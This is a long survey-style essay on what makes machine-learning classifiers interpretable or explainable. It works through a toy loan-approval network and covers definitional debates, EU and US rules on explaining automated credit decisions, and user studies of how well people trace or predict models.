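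Beisbart and Räz find the distinction between explainability and interpretability "rather stipulative". Computer scientists work hard to make networks explainable, which suggests that they don't mean a property every network already has. And those who want to make a network more interpretable want to understand the model; they don't usually start with an explanation that they would like to improve. Beisbart and Räz would treat the two words as equivalent and define both through understanding.

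The stipulation also has a practical drawback. If lawmakers adopted Erasmus and colleagues' definitions, requiring AI to be explainable would not exclude any network. They would have to require interpretability instead, as Erasmus and colleagues recommend.

### Interpretation as rewriting an explanation

Erasmus and colleagues use "interpretation" to mean taking an explanation that someone finds hard to understand and producing another that the person finds easier. They classify interpretations by how much of the explanation changes, how many cases the new one covers, and how closely it matches the original. The examples below all start from the loan network's arithmetic.

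| Type | What the new explanation does | Loan example |
|---|---|---|
| Total | changes the premises, the reasoning and the conclusion | "A = 0 and B = 1, so the output is 1" becomes "no high income but a guarantor, so approve" |
| Partial | keeps the conclusion but changes the premises or the reasoning | the approval follows from "one condition is enough" instead of the ReLU formula |
| Global | covers every case | "approve anyone with at least one of the two" |
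| Local | covers only some of the cases | "among people without a high income, approve those with a guarantor" |
| Approximative | matches the original closely but not perfectly | "approve anyone with a guarantor", which is right for three of the four possible applicants |
| Isomorphic | matches the original in a different form | the loan tree |

In this scheme, an explanation is local only relative to another that covers more cases. Erasmus and colleagues illustrate this with a network that outputs the absolute value of a number. For positive numbers, the simpler rule "the output equals the input" is enough. For people without a high income (A = 0), the loan network's formula likewise simplifies to ReLU(B) − ReLU(B − 1), which equals B.

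One interpretation can belong to several types. LIME's weighted sums are both local and approximative. Researchers can also approximate a whole network by generating many inputs, recording its outputs and training a decision tree on the pairs. They can make the tree as accurate as they like by letting it grow, but Erasmus and colleagues note that useful networks tend to produce very large trees. Cutting the tree down makes it easier to read but less accurate, so there is a trade-off between accuracy and understandability.

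When the tree matches the network almost perfectly, they describe the interpretation as isomorphic. Such an interpretation can help because a person may understand a tree but not the equivalent network, just as a person may understand a sentence in English but not its translation. However, "isomorphic" usually implies a match in structure, and here only the outputs match. Someone who reads the loan tree learns exactly who gets a loan, but not that the network adds the two features together at its first step.

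The scheme also requires an interpretation to be more understandable than the original explanation, but Erasmus and colleagues leave it to other theories to determine what makes an explanation understandable. They have separated the three terms, but "interpretability" and "understandability" are only as exact as the theory of understanding used to define them.

### Is defining the words the wrong task?

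Krishnan (2020) argues in *Against Interpretability* that the terms lack precise meanings when people apply them to algorithms. The paper argues that this also undermines technical definitions, because nobody can tell whether a formal property captures a concept without an adequate account of that concept.

It is also unclear whether people are supposed to understand the prediction, the inner workings that produced it, or the justification for it. *Against Interpretability* (Pedeferri, 2021), a summary of Krishnan's paper of the same title, quotes a comparison with people who account for an answer by describing "how their neurons are firing". The mammogram printout is this kind of account. But even a readable trace can fail to justify a decision, as with the tree that tests whether the application number is odd.

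Krishnan also argues that interpretability is usually a means to an end, such as avoiding discrimination, and that treating a lack of interpretability as the problem rules out other solutions from the start. For example, a lender can find out whether it approves men and women at different rates by comparing the rates, without examining the model. Grote (2023) takes a similar view of medicine in *The Allure of Simplicity*, arguing that opacity is a problem insofar as it threatens a model's ability to generalise or hinders good decisions by clinicians and machines together.

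Erasmus and colleagues think other solutions are plausible but say this is no reason to stop defining interpretability. Beisbart and Räz suggest that interpretability may have some value in itself. They also compare it to money, which is valuable because it serves many purposes.

Krishnan's argument about ends is convincing when people can measure the end from outside, as with a difference in approval rates, but less so when someone needs to follow the decision itself. A rejected applicant who suspects that a clerk recorded "no guarantor" by mistake has to know which tests the tree applied and the recorded answer to each, and comparing approval rates will not reveal these. The argument about precision is a good objection to vague definitions but does not show that precise ones are impossible. Krishnan acknowledges that the paper "does not make a decisive case" for giving up the concepts.

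### Including the reader

Several researchers try to be more precise by making the reader an explicit part of the definition. *A Peircean framework for explainable and human-centred artificial intelligence* (2026) holds that interpretability and explainability are different concepts, but that neither makes sense apart from an audience, a purpose and a context. Sokol and Flach (2021), in *Explainability Is in the Mind of the Beholder*, express a similar idea as a formula:

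Explainability = Reasoning(Transparency | Background Knowledge)

The formula means that people come to understand a model by reasoning about transparent information using what they already know. It lists the components of understanding and how they fit together. There is nothing to calculate, although the vertical bar resembles the notation for conditional probability.

Sokol and Flach use decision trees as an example. A diagram of a small tree is both transparent and explainable to someone who knows how to read trees and what the features mean. In a large tree, all the tests are still visible, but many people can no longer reason through them. A program can then do the reasoning, for example by finding a neighbouring leaf with the same parent but a different class. In the loan tree, the leaf that approves our applicant is next to one that rejects people without a guarantor, so the program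 would report that the guarantor made the difference.

In Erasmus and colleagues' usage, the mammogram printout makes the network explainable, but in Sokol and Flach's, the network is transparent at best, since no reader gains any understanding from the printout. Sokol and Flach also draw only one of the two distinctions we are looking for, because they put both interpretability and understandability in a long list of properties, along with transparency and simulatability, that allow a system to convey information.

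Sokol and Flach warn that being able to replicate a process does not imply understanding it. They refer to the Chinese Room, a thought experiment in which a person who doesn't know Chinese writes sensible replies in it by following a rulebook. A clerk could likewise fill in a worksheet for the loan network and get every number right without noticing that one condition is enough. A person can therefore trace a decision without understanding the model, and the earlier example of the clerk who knows the rule but not the steps shows that the reverse is also possible.

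Sokol and Flach suggest checking people's understanding by questioning them, as teachers do in exams. *Conceptualizing understanding in explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (Speith, Crook and colleagues, 2024) offers a guide to what the questions should cover. It proposes treating understanding as a set of abilities, grouped under six headings: recognizing, assessing, predicting, intervening, explaining and designing. In the loan case, a person might recognize what "guarantor" means in the tree, predict the decision for another applicant, or explain an approval to a customer.

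Speith and colleagues make this choice because philosophy, psychology, education and AI research all link understanding to abilities, and because researchers can test an ability more easily than an inner state. Asking people how well they understand something is a poor substitute for testing them. Speith and colleagues cite a 2002 experiment in which people systematically overestimated how well they understood everyday objects.

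Different people also need different abilities. When a company uses AI to rank job applicants, a rejected applicant may want to understand one output. The hiring manager may need to know how the system uses information about applicants, and the developer may need to know how the code does this.

Speith and colleagues don't claim to have captured everything about understanding, but their approach makes "understandable" more exact by splitting it into several abilities. We can ask whether people can predict the loan network's decisions, explain them or change them, rather than just whether they understand the network.

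People can still disagree about what an ability shows. Kim and Páez both take the ability to answer what-if questions as a sign of understanding, but Páez adds that people who merely change inputs and watch the outputs are generalising from weak evidence. Páez thinks real counterfactual reasoning requires knowing how the model works. This seems too strict for the loan example, where an adviser could submit all four possible applications and know every answer for certain. With thirty features, the adviser could try only a tiny fraction of the possible applications, and Páez's worry would be justified.

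### An equation for interpretability

Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2025), in *Foundations of Interpretable Models*, start from one ability, that of reaching the same results as the model, and turn it into an equation. Let m be the model, h the user's own way of drawing a conclusion, and t a translation from the model's symbols into the user's terms. The model is interpretable to that user under that translation if, for every input x,

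t(m(x)) = h(t(x)).

On the left, the model classifies the input and we translate the result. On the right, we translate the input and the user draws a conclusion. Barbiero and colleagues use the term "inference equivariance" to mean that both procedures give the same result.

For our applicant, x is (0, 1). The loan network outputs 1, which translates as "approve". By the other route, (0, 1) translates as "no high income, but a guarantor". A user who knows that one condition is enough concludes "approve", so the two sides agree. The equation has to hold for the other three inputs too. Here are the results for that user and for two others who have the wrong idea of the rule:

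| Applicant (A, B) | Network, translated | User who thinks either condition is enough | User who thinks only the guarantor counts | User who thinks the lender requires both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | reject | reject | reject | reject |
| (0, 1) | approve | approve | approve | reject |
| (1, 0) | approve | approve | reject | reject |
| (1, 1) | approve | approve | approve | approve |

The network is the same in every column, but it is fully interpretable only to the first user. Interpretability in this sense is a relation between a model and a person. It also comes in degrees, because the equation can hold for some inputs and not others. The second user agrees with the network on three of the four inputs, and the third user on two.

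Counting inputs can mislead, though. If nearly all real applicants had a high income and no guarantor, the second user would be wrong about nearly everyone. Anyone who reports a degree of interpretability should therefore state which inputs it covers and how common they are.

Barbiero and colleagues point out that every function is interpretable in principle, since some user and some translation will always satisfy the equation. "The model is interpretable" therefore means little until someone specifies the user and the translation. Suppose that t turns both approvals and rejections into the word "decided", and that the user always answers "decided". The equation then holds for every input, although the user knows nothing about the model. Barbiero and colleagues rule out such cases by also requiring that translations preserve concepts. For example, a translation can turn "red" into the Latin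 "rubrum", because the same objects fit both words, but not into "unum" (one).

The translation could also swap the two loan features, so that A means "guarantor" and B means "high income". The equation would still hold for all four inputs, because the loan rule treats the features alike, but the user would wrongly believe that our applicant got the loan because of a high income. Perfect agreement about decisions therefore doesn't guarantee that the user has the right feature in mind. Barbiero and colleagues call this kind of mix-up a reasoning shortcut and note that finding the right translation takes additional information.

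### Too many inputs to check

Checking the equation for the loan network takes four comparisons. Each additional yes/no feature doubles that number, so a small image of 100 black or white pixels would require 2¹⁰⁰ comparisons, or about 1.3 × 10³⁰. At a billion comparisons per second, this would take around 40 trillion years. Checking only the training cases would be quicker, but Barbiero and colleagues note that it guarantees nothing about new cases.

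We may not need a guarantee. If interpretability is a matter of degree, a random sample can estimate the degree. A user who agrees with the model on all 300 randomly chosen cases probably disagrees with it on no more than about 1% of cases like those. For small trees, if the user can write down their own idea of the rule as a tree, the path-by-path method for comparing two trees will find any disagreement without listing every input.

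Barbiero and colleagues solve this by reducing the number of features. They assume that once we know a small set of concepts, the raw input adds no information about the output. The table then needs one row for each combination of concept values instead of each combination of pixels. If the lender receives applications as 100-pixel images and one part of the system extracts two concepts from them, high income and guarantor, the table shrinks from about 10³⁰ rows to four.

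They also prove that a user can complete the check in fewer than exponentially many steps, relative to the number of features, if and only if there is a smaller set of concepts of this kind and a sound translation for them. But the proof relies on counting rows in a table, so the "only if" applies to checking by table, not to every method. For example, comparing two small trees path by path takes few steps even when every feature matters.

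The four-row table covers only the step from concepts to decision. Another part of the system extracts the concepts from pixels, and that part may be a black box. If it detects a guarantor where there is none, the user will fully follow the rest of the decision and still be wrong about the applicant. The concepts may also leave out something that matters, which would make the model less accurate.

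### Same results, different steps

The equation compares only results, and the three loan models always give the same results. For a given user and translation, the tree, the weighted sum and the network therefore all satisfy it or all fail it. The clerk who knows only the rule satisfies it for all three. Barbiero and colleagues' main definition is exact, but it covers predicting a model's results correctly rather than tracing how the model reaches them.

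In an appendix, they add that to understand a model fully, a user must also understand its structure and parameters, and be able to change a parameter and still reach the same results as the model. This requirement does separate the loan models. If someone changes the bias in the weighted sum from −1 to −3, our applicant's total falls to −1, a rejection, while a person who meets both conditions still gets 1. A user who understands the formula can work this out, but the clerk who knows only the rule cannot. The tree has no bias, so the question does not arise for it. However, the requirement still only compares the user's results with the model's, though for more models, and a user could in theory memorize the effects of some changes.

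We could get closer to tracing by applying the equation at every step, not just at the end. The version with concepts already includes one intermediate stage between the input and the decision, and we could add others. For the loan network, the user would have to know that our applicant's hidden values are 1 and 0 and that the output is 1. Someone who has worked through the arithmetic passes this test, but the clerk fails it. A reader of the income-first tree would also fail the test for the guarantor-first tree.

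The stricter test is as exact as the original, but for the mammogram network, the user would have to match millions of intermediate values, which amounts to working through the printout. How many stages a person needs to match depends on what they want to do with the decision.

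## What does a user need in order to follow a decision?

A person who wants to follow a decision may be trying to follow the whole model, one part of it, or the training that produced it. Lipton treats these as three levels of transparency. The whole model is transparent if it passes the test of simulatability, as all three loan models do. Its parts are transparent, which Lipton calls decomposability, if every input, parameter and calculation makes sense by itself, as the question "Is income high?" does in the loan tree. The third level, algorithmic transparency, concerns the training procedure. Training a linear model provably reaches a single solution, even on unseen data, but Lipton points out that deep learning has no such guarantee.

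A part that looks clear can still mislead. In Lipton's example, a model of flu risk may give vaccination a positive or negative weight depending on whether the model also includes features such as old age. The loan sum has the same weakness, because the guarantor is worth 2 points in a formula that also includes income. Suppose the lender dropped income and retrained the model on records where nearly everyone without a guarantor had a high income. Almost everyone in those records would have repaid, whether or not they had a guarantor, so the guarantor's weight could shrink to nearly nothing.

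Tracing our applicant's approval involves the model and its parts, but not the training. Even so, there are several ways to fail.

### Five requirements

A user needs access to both the model and the input. An applicant cannot trace a decision through a tree that is kept secret. A clerk who has the tree but sees only the result "approve" cannot trace the decision either, because two different paths lead to that result. Incorrect input is harder to notice than missing input. If someone typed "no guarantor" by mistake, a user could trace every step to the rejection correctly and still miss the error unless they compared the record with the application form.

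The reader also has to understand the features. If the lender renamed the guarantor feature "x₂", the clerk could still reach the right leaf but could not tell the applicant what led there. Lipton's test for parts excludes models with anonymous or heavily engineered features for this reason. Readers can also misunderstand familiar words. Suppose the tree counts an income as high if it is at least €50,000. An applicant who earns €45,000, considers that high and has no guarantor will trace the tree to an approval but be rejected.

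The steps must be few enough for the reader to keep track of them and finish in the time available. How much the reader has to remember depends on the type of model. With a tree, readers only have to keep their place, and with a weighted sum they keep one running total. With a network, they need all the results from one layer before they can finish any unit in the next, which is two numbers in the loan network but 100 in a network with 100 hidden units. Following a decision through a large tree can still take little time, because one applicant's path can be short.

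Some readers lack the skill to carry out the steps, and a single example may not show this. A clerk who doesn't know what ReLU means might leave it out. The loan network's formula would then become (A + B) − (A + B − 1), which equals 1 for everybody. The clerk would correctly approve three of the four possible applicants, including ours, but would also approve someone with neither a high income nor a guarantor.

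Finally, the reader may need to know what would have changed the result, which one path often does not show. Consider a stricter lender that requires both a high income and a guarantor, and tests income first. An applicant with neither gets the one-line trace "income is not high, reject". A better-paid job alone would not change the result, because the applicant would then fail the guarantor test. The full tree shows this, but the trace does not mention guarantors, so the applicant could easily conclude that a higher income would be enough.

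### Contrasts and selected causes

*Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (Miller, 2019) reviews what philosophers, psychologists and cognitive scientists had learned about how people explain things to one another. One of its main findings is that "why" questions are contrastive. People want to know why one thing happened rather than another, though they often don't state the alternative.

If our applicant asks "Why was I approved?", the answer depends on what she is comparing the approval with, but the trace is the same in each case. She might be thinking of a sister with the same income, whom the lender rejected. Then the answer is the guarantor, and the income test is irrelevant because both sisters got the same result on it. If she is thinking of last year, when the same lender rejected her, the answer depends on last year's record and perhaps on last year's tree. If she had expected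 a smaller loan, the trace contains no answer, because the tree can only approve or reject.

Miller also found that people rarely want the complete set of causes, and usually pick out one or two, often the unusual ones. The space shuttle Challenger could not have exploded in 1986 without oxygen, but people blame a faulty seal because there is always oxygen in the air. A trace gives the complete set. For a weighted sum with thirty features, it lists thirty contributions, and the applicant has to work out which of them deserve attention.

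Selecting a reason from the trace requires information that the trace doesn't contain. Suppose the original lender rejects someone with neither a high income nor a guarantor. If most applicants have a guarantor and few have a high income, the missing guarantor is the unusual fact, and most people would probably give it as the reason. If most applicants earn well, people would probably mention the income instead. The tree lists both failed tests in the same order in either case.

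Much of this research is about how people explain everyday events and each other's behaviour, so applying it to classifiers assumes that the findings hold there too. That seems a safe assumption for letters to loan applicants, who will read them with their usual habits. But a short answer isn't necessarily a good one, since the selected cause may be the one that sounds most natural rather than the one that mattered. Someone who has the whole model can work out a contrastive answer and check it, but someone who receives only a trace has to do this alone, if that is possible at all.

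### Source, depth and scope

Sheh and Monteath (2026), in *Defining Explainable AI for Requirements Analysis*, offer a way to state what a given use of AI requires of an explanation. They classify explanations along three dimensions:

| Dimension | Options | Loan example |
|---|---|---|
| Source | introspective: from the process that made the decision | the tree's own path |
| | post hoc rationalisation: from an outside observer or a separate system | the adviser's report after submitting trial applications |
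| Depth | attribute: how the model used the features | "there was a guarantor, so approve" |
| | model: also how training produced the model | "the tree tests for guarantors because past borrowers who had one repaid" |
| Scope | justification: about a particular decision or group of decisions | "you were approved because of your guarantor" |
| | teaching: about the model more generally | "either condition is enough" |

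The source of an explanation matters because infinitely many accounts can fit any finite set of decisions, but only one matches the process that produced them. Sheh and Monteath warn that users may be unable to tell whether an explanation reflects that process or only fits the decisions. A complete printout of a network is also introspective in a sense, but they consider it useless for all but the most trivial problems.

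Within attribute explanations, Sheh and Monteath distinguish knowing which features the model used (attribute identity) from knowing how it used them (attribute use). "We considered your income and whether you have a guarantor" gives only the identity. It is true of the original lender, which requires one condition, and of the stricter lender, which requires both. It would even be true of a lender that counted having a guarantor against an applicant. According to Sheh and Monteath, importance scores and heatmaps are attribute identity explanations, while a decision tree or a chain of logical rules shows attribute use.

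They think this difference explains much of the dispute over whether neural networks are explainable. Researchers who are satisfied with a list of the features that contributed can call the networks explainable, while those who want to know how the features worked together may disagree. An account of attribute use can also come from outside the model. The adviser who tests all four possible applications can report exactly where the decision changes, which meets Sheh and Monteath's condition that the account include information about decision boundaries.

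### What the law gives the person affected

In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions about them. The Court of Justice's ruling in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) addresses whether a formula or a description of every step is enough.

A mobile phone operator had refused a customer, known in the judgment as CK, a contract costing €10 a month, based on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The company told CK that it had given certain socio-demographic data equal weight in her score, and resisted saying more because of trade secrets. The information it gave her suggested that her credit was very good, which is hard to reconcile with the refusal.

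An Austrian court ruled that the company had broken the GDPR, and a court in Vienna then had to decide what the company must disclose. The Vienna court appointed an expert, who asked for what amounts to a full trace: CK's data, the mathematical formula, the value CK received for each factor, and the intervals within which different data received the same value. The expert also asked for the scores that the same rule had produced in the six months before and after CK's, so that CK could verify the information.

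The Court of Justice set a different standard, under which people have a right to a concise and intelligible explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to their data. Neither "the mere communication of a complex mathematical formula" nor a detailed description of all the steps is concise and intelligible enough. The complexity of the system does not excuse the company from explaining it. For a credit profile like CK's, the judgment suggests that it could be enough to tell the person how far different data would have changed the result.

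Under the judgment, therefore, a long trace is inadequate but an answer to a what-if question may be adequate, which agrees well with Miller's findings. The judgment does not necessarily rule out short traces. The objection to describing every step is that the description would be too long and hard to understand, whereas the loan tree's two lines are short and easy to understand. The court might still find them inadequate if the applicant could not tell from them what would have changed the decision.

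Two official texts differ slightly on whether people must learn how the company used their data. One paragraph of the judgment, in the provisional English version, says that they must be able to understand which of their data the company used. The Court of Justice's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), adds "and how they have been used". The press release is not binding, but the difference probably matters little, since the ruling itself requires an explanation of the procedure. Telling people only which data the company used, which Sheh and Monteath call attribute identity, is therefore unlikely to be enough.

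A company that considers the information a trade secret must give it to the supervisory authority or the court, which then balances the interests and decides how much the person may see. An applicant may therefore never see the formula, even though the authority or court has checked it. The Court of Justice also rejected an Austrian provision that, as a rule, denied access whenever it would compromise a trade secret.

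The EU's AI Act also lets people demand "clear and meaningful explanations" of an AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements, according to the European Commission's *Article 86* page. The decision must have a legal or similarly significant effect that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The right covers most of the high-risk systems listed in Annex III, which includes credit scoring according to Secure Privacy, a compliance company. It applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right. A contribution published by AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, argues that the right's practical effect may be limited because it "lingers in the shadow" of the GDPR. It could still help people when an employee makes the final decision based on an AI system's output, because the GDPR's rules concern decisions based solely on automated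 processing.

The provision on the European Commission's *Article 13* page protects a different group: deployers, the organisations that use high-risk systems. It requires these systems to be transparent enough for deployers to "interpret a system's output and use it appropriately". Instructions must describe the system's accuracy and limitations and, where applicable, its ability to provide information that helps explain its output. The provision does not require anyone to be able to reproduce the calculation.

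The two articles apply from different dates. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed Article 13 and most of the other rules for high-risk systems, partly because technical standards were lacking. Article 13 will now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems in Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to those covered by product legislation. The European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, reports that only one of the standards for high-risk systems had been published by then.

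Article 86 has applied since 2 August 2026, the Act's general date of application, because the amendment did not postpone it. But it covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that classify systems as high-risk do not apply until December 2027, so it is unclear whether anyone can use the right before then.

American law is more specific about credit. Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, requires lenders to give the principal reasons for a refusal. Telling applicants that they failed to reach a qualifying score is not enough. The official commentary sets no fixed number of reasons but says that more than four are unlikely to help the applicant, so a lender whose score uses thirty factors has to choose which ones to report. The commentary accepts several methods, such as choosing the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below the average of all applicants,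 or of those who only just passed.

The lender must give its real reasons, even if applicants cannot see how these relate to creditworthiness, but it does not have to say how or why a factor counted against someone. In the commentary's example, the lender can state "length of residence" instead of "too short a period of residence", which is attribute identity. A person with neither a high income nor a guarantor could receive the same notice, "income; no guarantor", from the original lender and from one that required both. Only the original lender would approve the person after a pay rise, and the notice would not show this.

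### Which needs a trace meets

A trace is most useful to the person affected when the record is wrong, because it shows which recorded answers to dispute. Under the GDPR, the right to check the data is separate from the right to learn about the logic, so a person may need to use both. A trace is less useful to someone who wants a different result next time, as the one-line rejection by the stricter lender shows. That person needs to know which changes would be enough to get it.

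A professional who uses a classifier's output has to decide whether to act on it. Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, propose judging explanations by how much they improve such decisions. In their example, a physician deciding whether to order a biopsy scores 1 for a biopsy that finds the disease, 0 for an unnecessary one, and something in between for not ordering one. They prove that an explanation computed from the patient's features and the model's prediction does not help an ideal decision-maker. This person already has all the features and knows exactly how they relate to the disease, so the explanation gives them no new information.

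Real physicians and loan officers don't make perfect use of the information they have, so an explanation can still help them. Using hospital records and a score of 0.5 for not ordering a biopsy, Guo and colleagues estimate that perfect use of the features would add about 0.12 to the physician's average score, so an explanation could add at most that much. This is roughly a quarter of what the physician could score without looking at the patient. They also cite a meta-analysis of 370 studies of people making decisions with AI, about half of which provided explanations. It found no significant improvement in decision quality from the explanations, though they could still help in some tasks because the result is an average over many.

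The loan tree's trace shows a loan officer that our applicant's approval depends on the guarantor. An officer who has just heard that the guarantor is bankrupt would then know to stop the loan. The word "approve" alone would give the officer no reason to connect the bankruptcy with the approval. But the trace cannot show whether having a guarantor generally predicts repayment.

Developers need to know about the model itself. A trace can show a developer which test led to the wrong decision about an applicant, but not why training put that test there. Sheh and Monteath give the example of a military system that mistakes a turtle for a weapon. A heatmap might show which part of the image was responsible, but the people in charge would also want to know how the training data led to the error, because this may suggest where else the system will make it. Sheh and Monteath think research has largely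 neglected such explanations.

Sheh and Monteath would allow an explanation to be plausible rather than true for some ordinary users, such as someone asking a service robot why it took an unexpected route. This is reasonable if nothing important depends on the answer. It would be a bad rule for loans, because applicants may change jobs or look for a guarantor based on the explanation, and both EU and US law require the actual reasons.

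Auditors need to know how the classifier actually reached its decisions, and they usually need to examine more than one. Sheh and Monteath say that uses such as forensic investigation and compliance require introspective explanations, but that presentation may matter less because these users are strongly motivated to understand the system. An auditor can therefore work through a long trace that would be useless to an applicant. The European Union's amendment to the AI Act allows its AI Office to order companies to provide access to the systems it supervises and to explain them.

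How much an auditor learns from one trace depends on the type of model. The loan tree's trace for our applicant shows only one of the tree's three paths and doesn't cover people with a high income. The weighted sum's trace includes every weight, even the weight on income, which is multiplied by 0 for our applicant, so an auditor can use it to calculate the decision for any other applicant. A network's written-out trace also contains the entire model, but when the network is large, the trace is of little use to a reader, like the mammogram printout.

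## Can people trace the models that are called interpretable?

Experiments on this question have measured whether people can carry out a model's steps, predict what it will do with other inputs, or state its rule, and whether they feel that they understand it. Someone who does well on one of these measures may fail on another, so a study's conclusion that people "understood" a model depends heavily on which of them it used.

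### Working through a model by hand

In an earlier experiment (2019), Slack and colleagues asked people to work out a classifier's output themselves. They recruited 1,000 people online with at least a high-school education, and analysed the answers of the 930 who passed an addition check and said they had made a full effort. Each person received a decision tree, a logistic regression and a small neural network, in random order. The models had two to five features, which were given names such as "a" and "b" so that nobody could rely on subject knowledge.

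Participants first worked out the model's yes/no answer for one input. The researchers then changed one feature slightly and asked for the new answer. With the regression and the network, participants could see their earlier calculations but had no blanks for redoing them, so they had to judge how the change would affect the answer.

| Model | Correct on the original input | Correct after a small change | Correct on both |
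|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 717 (77%) | 719 (77%) | 594 (64%) |
| Logistic regression | 592 (64%) | 579 (62%) | 425 (46%) |
| Neural network | 556 (60%) | 499 (54%) | 337 (36%) |
| Guessing | 50% | 50% | 25% |

People did best with trees on every measure. On the original input, the gap between the regression and the network could have been due to chance. After the input was changed, people did clearly better with the regression than with the network, and their answers about the network were statistically no better than guesses.

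The percentages overstate how many people could do the task, because guessing alone gives 50%. On the original input, 213 people gave the wrong answer for the tree. If they were guessing, about 213 others guessed correctly, which leaves 504 of the 930 (54%) who could do the task. The same calculation gives 27% for the regression and 20% for the network. After the small change, the estimates are 55%, 25% and 7%. These figures are rough, since some wrong answers must have been arithmetic slips rather than guesses. But they suggest that nearly half of the participants could not reliably follow a tree, the model that most researchers consider the easiest to read. They also suggest that people who could run a tree or a regression could usually handle a small change to the input, while many who could run the network could not.

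The comparison between trees and regressions is not entirely fair. Participants saw the tree as a diagram and the regression as a worksheet. In the worksheet's last step, they had to calculate 1/(1 + 2.7^−total) with a search engine and answer "yes" if the result was above 0.5. This calculation was unnecessary because the result is above 0.5 exactly when the total is positive. People might well have done better with a worksheet that used only the sign of the total, as the loan formula does.

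### Counting the effort

Slack and colleagues counted operations to compare the effort each model required. Each test on a tree's path counts as three operations: fetching the feature's value, checking whether the path ends there, and making the comparison. Additions and multiplications in the other models also count.

Participants took longer as the number of operations rose, and some spent more than 30 minutes on a network. Accuracy clearly fell as the number of operations rose for trees, but there was no clear trend within the regressions or within the networks. Participants consistently failed on the largest networks, so the researchers suggested that people may struggle with any model that takes more than about 100 operations. The study included no tree or regression of that length, which for a tree would mean a path of about 33 tests, so it cannot show whether people failed because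 of the number of operations or the type of model.

The count is also a crude measure of human effort. Fetching a value and multiplying −220 by −0.09, a calculation from the regression worksheet, each count as one operation. The two are similar for a computer, but for most people the multiplication takes much longer and is easier to get wrong.

In *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (2019), Lage and colleagues varied the complexity of rule sets by changing the number of lines, the number of terms in each line's output, how often conditions repeated, and whether a group of conditions had its own name. An earlier paper on these experiments, *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?* (2018), gives an example in which "windy" means that an alien is checking the news or coughing. Later rules can then use "windy" instead of repeating both conditions.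 A lender could similarly define "secured" as "has a high income or a guarantor".

According to Slack and colleagues' summary, Lage's team ran six studies with 150 people each. Participants worked out a rule set's output, checked a proposed output, or said what would happen if the input changed. They took longer with more complex rule sets, but the researchers found no significant link between complexity and accuracy. The extra time apparently made up for the complexity. A loan officer with a queue of applicants might not have that time, so the result does not show that complexity is harmless in practice.

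Fürnkranz and colleagues quote Pazzani, who objected in 2000 that no study had shown that people find smaller models more comprehensible. These experiments partly address that objection. There is now good evidence that smaller models save time, but the evidence that they prevent mistakes is weaker and comes mainly from decision trees.

### Predicting what a model will do

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested whether showing people a model's workings helps them predict its output and use it. In a series of experiments, 3,800 participants saw models that made identical predictions but differed in the number of features and in whether the calculation was visible. People who could see the calculation of a model with few features were better at predicting its output.

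However, people who could see the model's calculation were no better at following the model when doing so would have helped. They were also worse at noticing and correcting its large mistakes, apparently because they had too much information to take in. This seriously weakens the common argument that people can supervise a model if they can see how it works. A loan officer busy adding up points may be less likely to notice that the total makes no sense for the applicant.

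Using fewer features may help people predict a model's output without helping them judge its accuracy. In *Challenging common interpretability assumptions in feature attribution explanations* (2020), participants used explanations of two black-box models to judge which was more accurate, and the experiment found no evidence that the number of features in the explanations affected their success.

Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, asked whether post hoc explanations help people predict a neural network. They gave 32 undergraduates, all with some training in computer science or statistics, networks that classified film reviews as positive or negative or predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. They tested five types of explanation:

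- LIME, the weighted sum fitted around one input.
- Anchor, a rule under which the prediction rarely changes.
- A sequence of edits that leads to a different prediction.
- The most similar example from a set of typical cases, which came from a specially built network.
- A combination of all these.

In one version of the test, students studied 16 examples with the network's predictions, then predicted its output for new inputs. They then studied the same examples with explanations and repeated the predictions. Hase and Bansal made sure the network was wrong on half of the inputs in this version, so students could not succeed by giving the true answer. In the other version, students saw an input and the network's output and predicted the output for an edited copy of the input, first without an explanation and then with one.

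Without explanations, students answered correctly about 63% of the time on reviews and 71% on incomes. LIME raised accuracy on incomes by 11 percentage points, with a margin of error of 9. The similar examples raised accuracy on edited inputs by nearly 10 points, with a margin of about 9. There was no other clear improvement, even when the methods were combined. These two gains are uncertain, because Hase and Bansal tested 20 differences, and at their threshold one in 20 would look significant by chance. Some of the ten pairings of method and data also had only three or four students.

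In one failure, the network rated a review positive, and Anchor's explanation was that the word "bittersweet" was enough for that prediction. An edited version had "teary" in place of "bittersweet" and two other changes, and the network rated it negative. Anchor's rule did not apply to a review without the word, so it gave students no help. With all the explanation methods taken together, only 7 of 13 answers were right.

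### Reading curves and heatmaps

More recent studies have tested newer kinds of interpretable model. *Interpretability-by-Design with Accurate Locally Additive Models and Conditional Feature Effects* (2026) compares two extensions of the weighted sum. The basic version, a generalized additive model, gives each feature a curve instead of a single weight, and a reader adds up the values from the curves. This works badly when the effect of one feature depends on another. When predicting bicycle rentals, the paper's example, the effect of the hour depends on whether people are going to work.

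A common solution is to add a heatmap for each important pair of features. A reader who wants to know the effect of the hour must then combine its curve with several heatmaps. The paper instead proposes separate hour curves for working days and days off. At 8 am, the model adds 246 rentals on a working day and subtracts 122 on a day off, and the reader can take each number directly from the corresponding curve.

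In the paper's user study, 25 people answered multiple-choice questions about how the prediction would change as the hour changed. They were right 54% of the time with the separate curves and 34% with the heatmaps. The gap was widest on the question of how long the prediction would take to fall by 50 rentals, which 40% got right with the curves and only 12%, or three people, with the heatmaps. Unless that question had more than eight options, they would have done better by guessing, which suggests that the heatmaps misled them.

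Expertise did not help with the heatmaps. The thirteen participants who rated themselves advanced or expert in machine learning were right 31% of the time with heatmaps and 65% with curves. Researchers routinely call this type of model interpretable.

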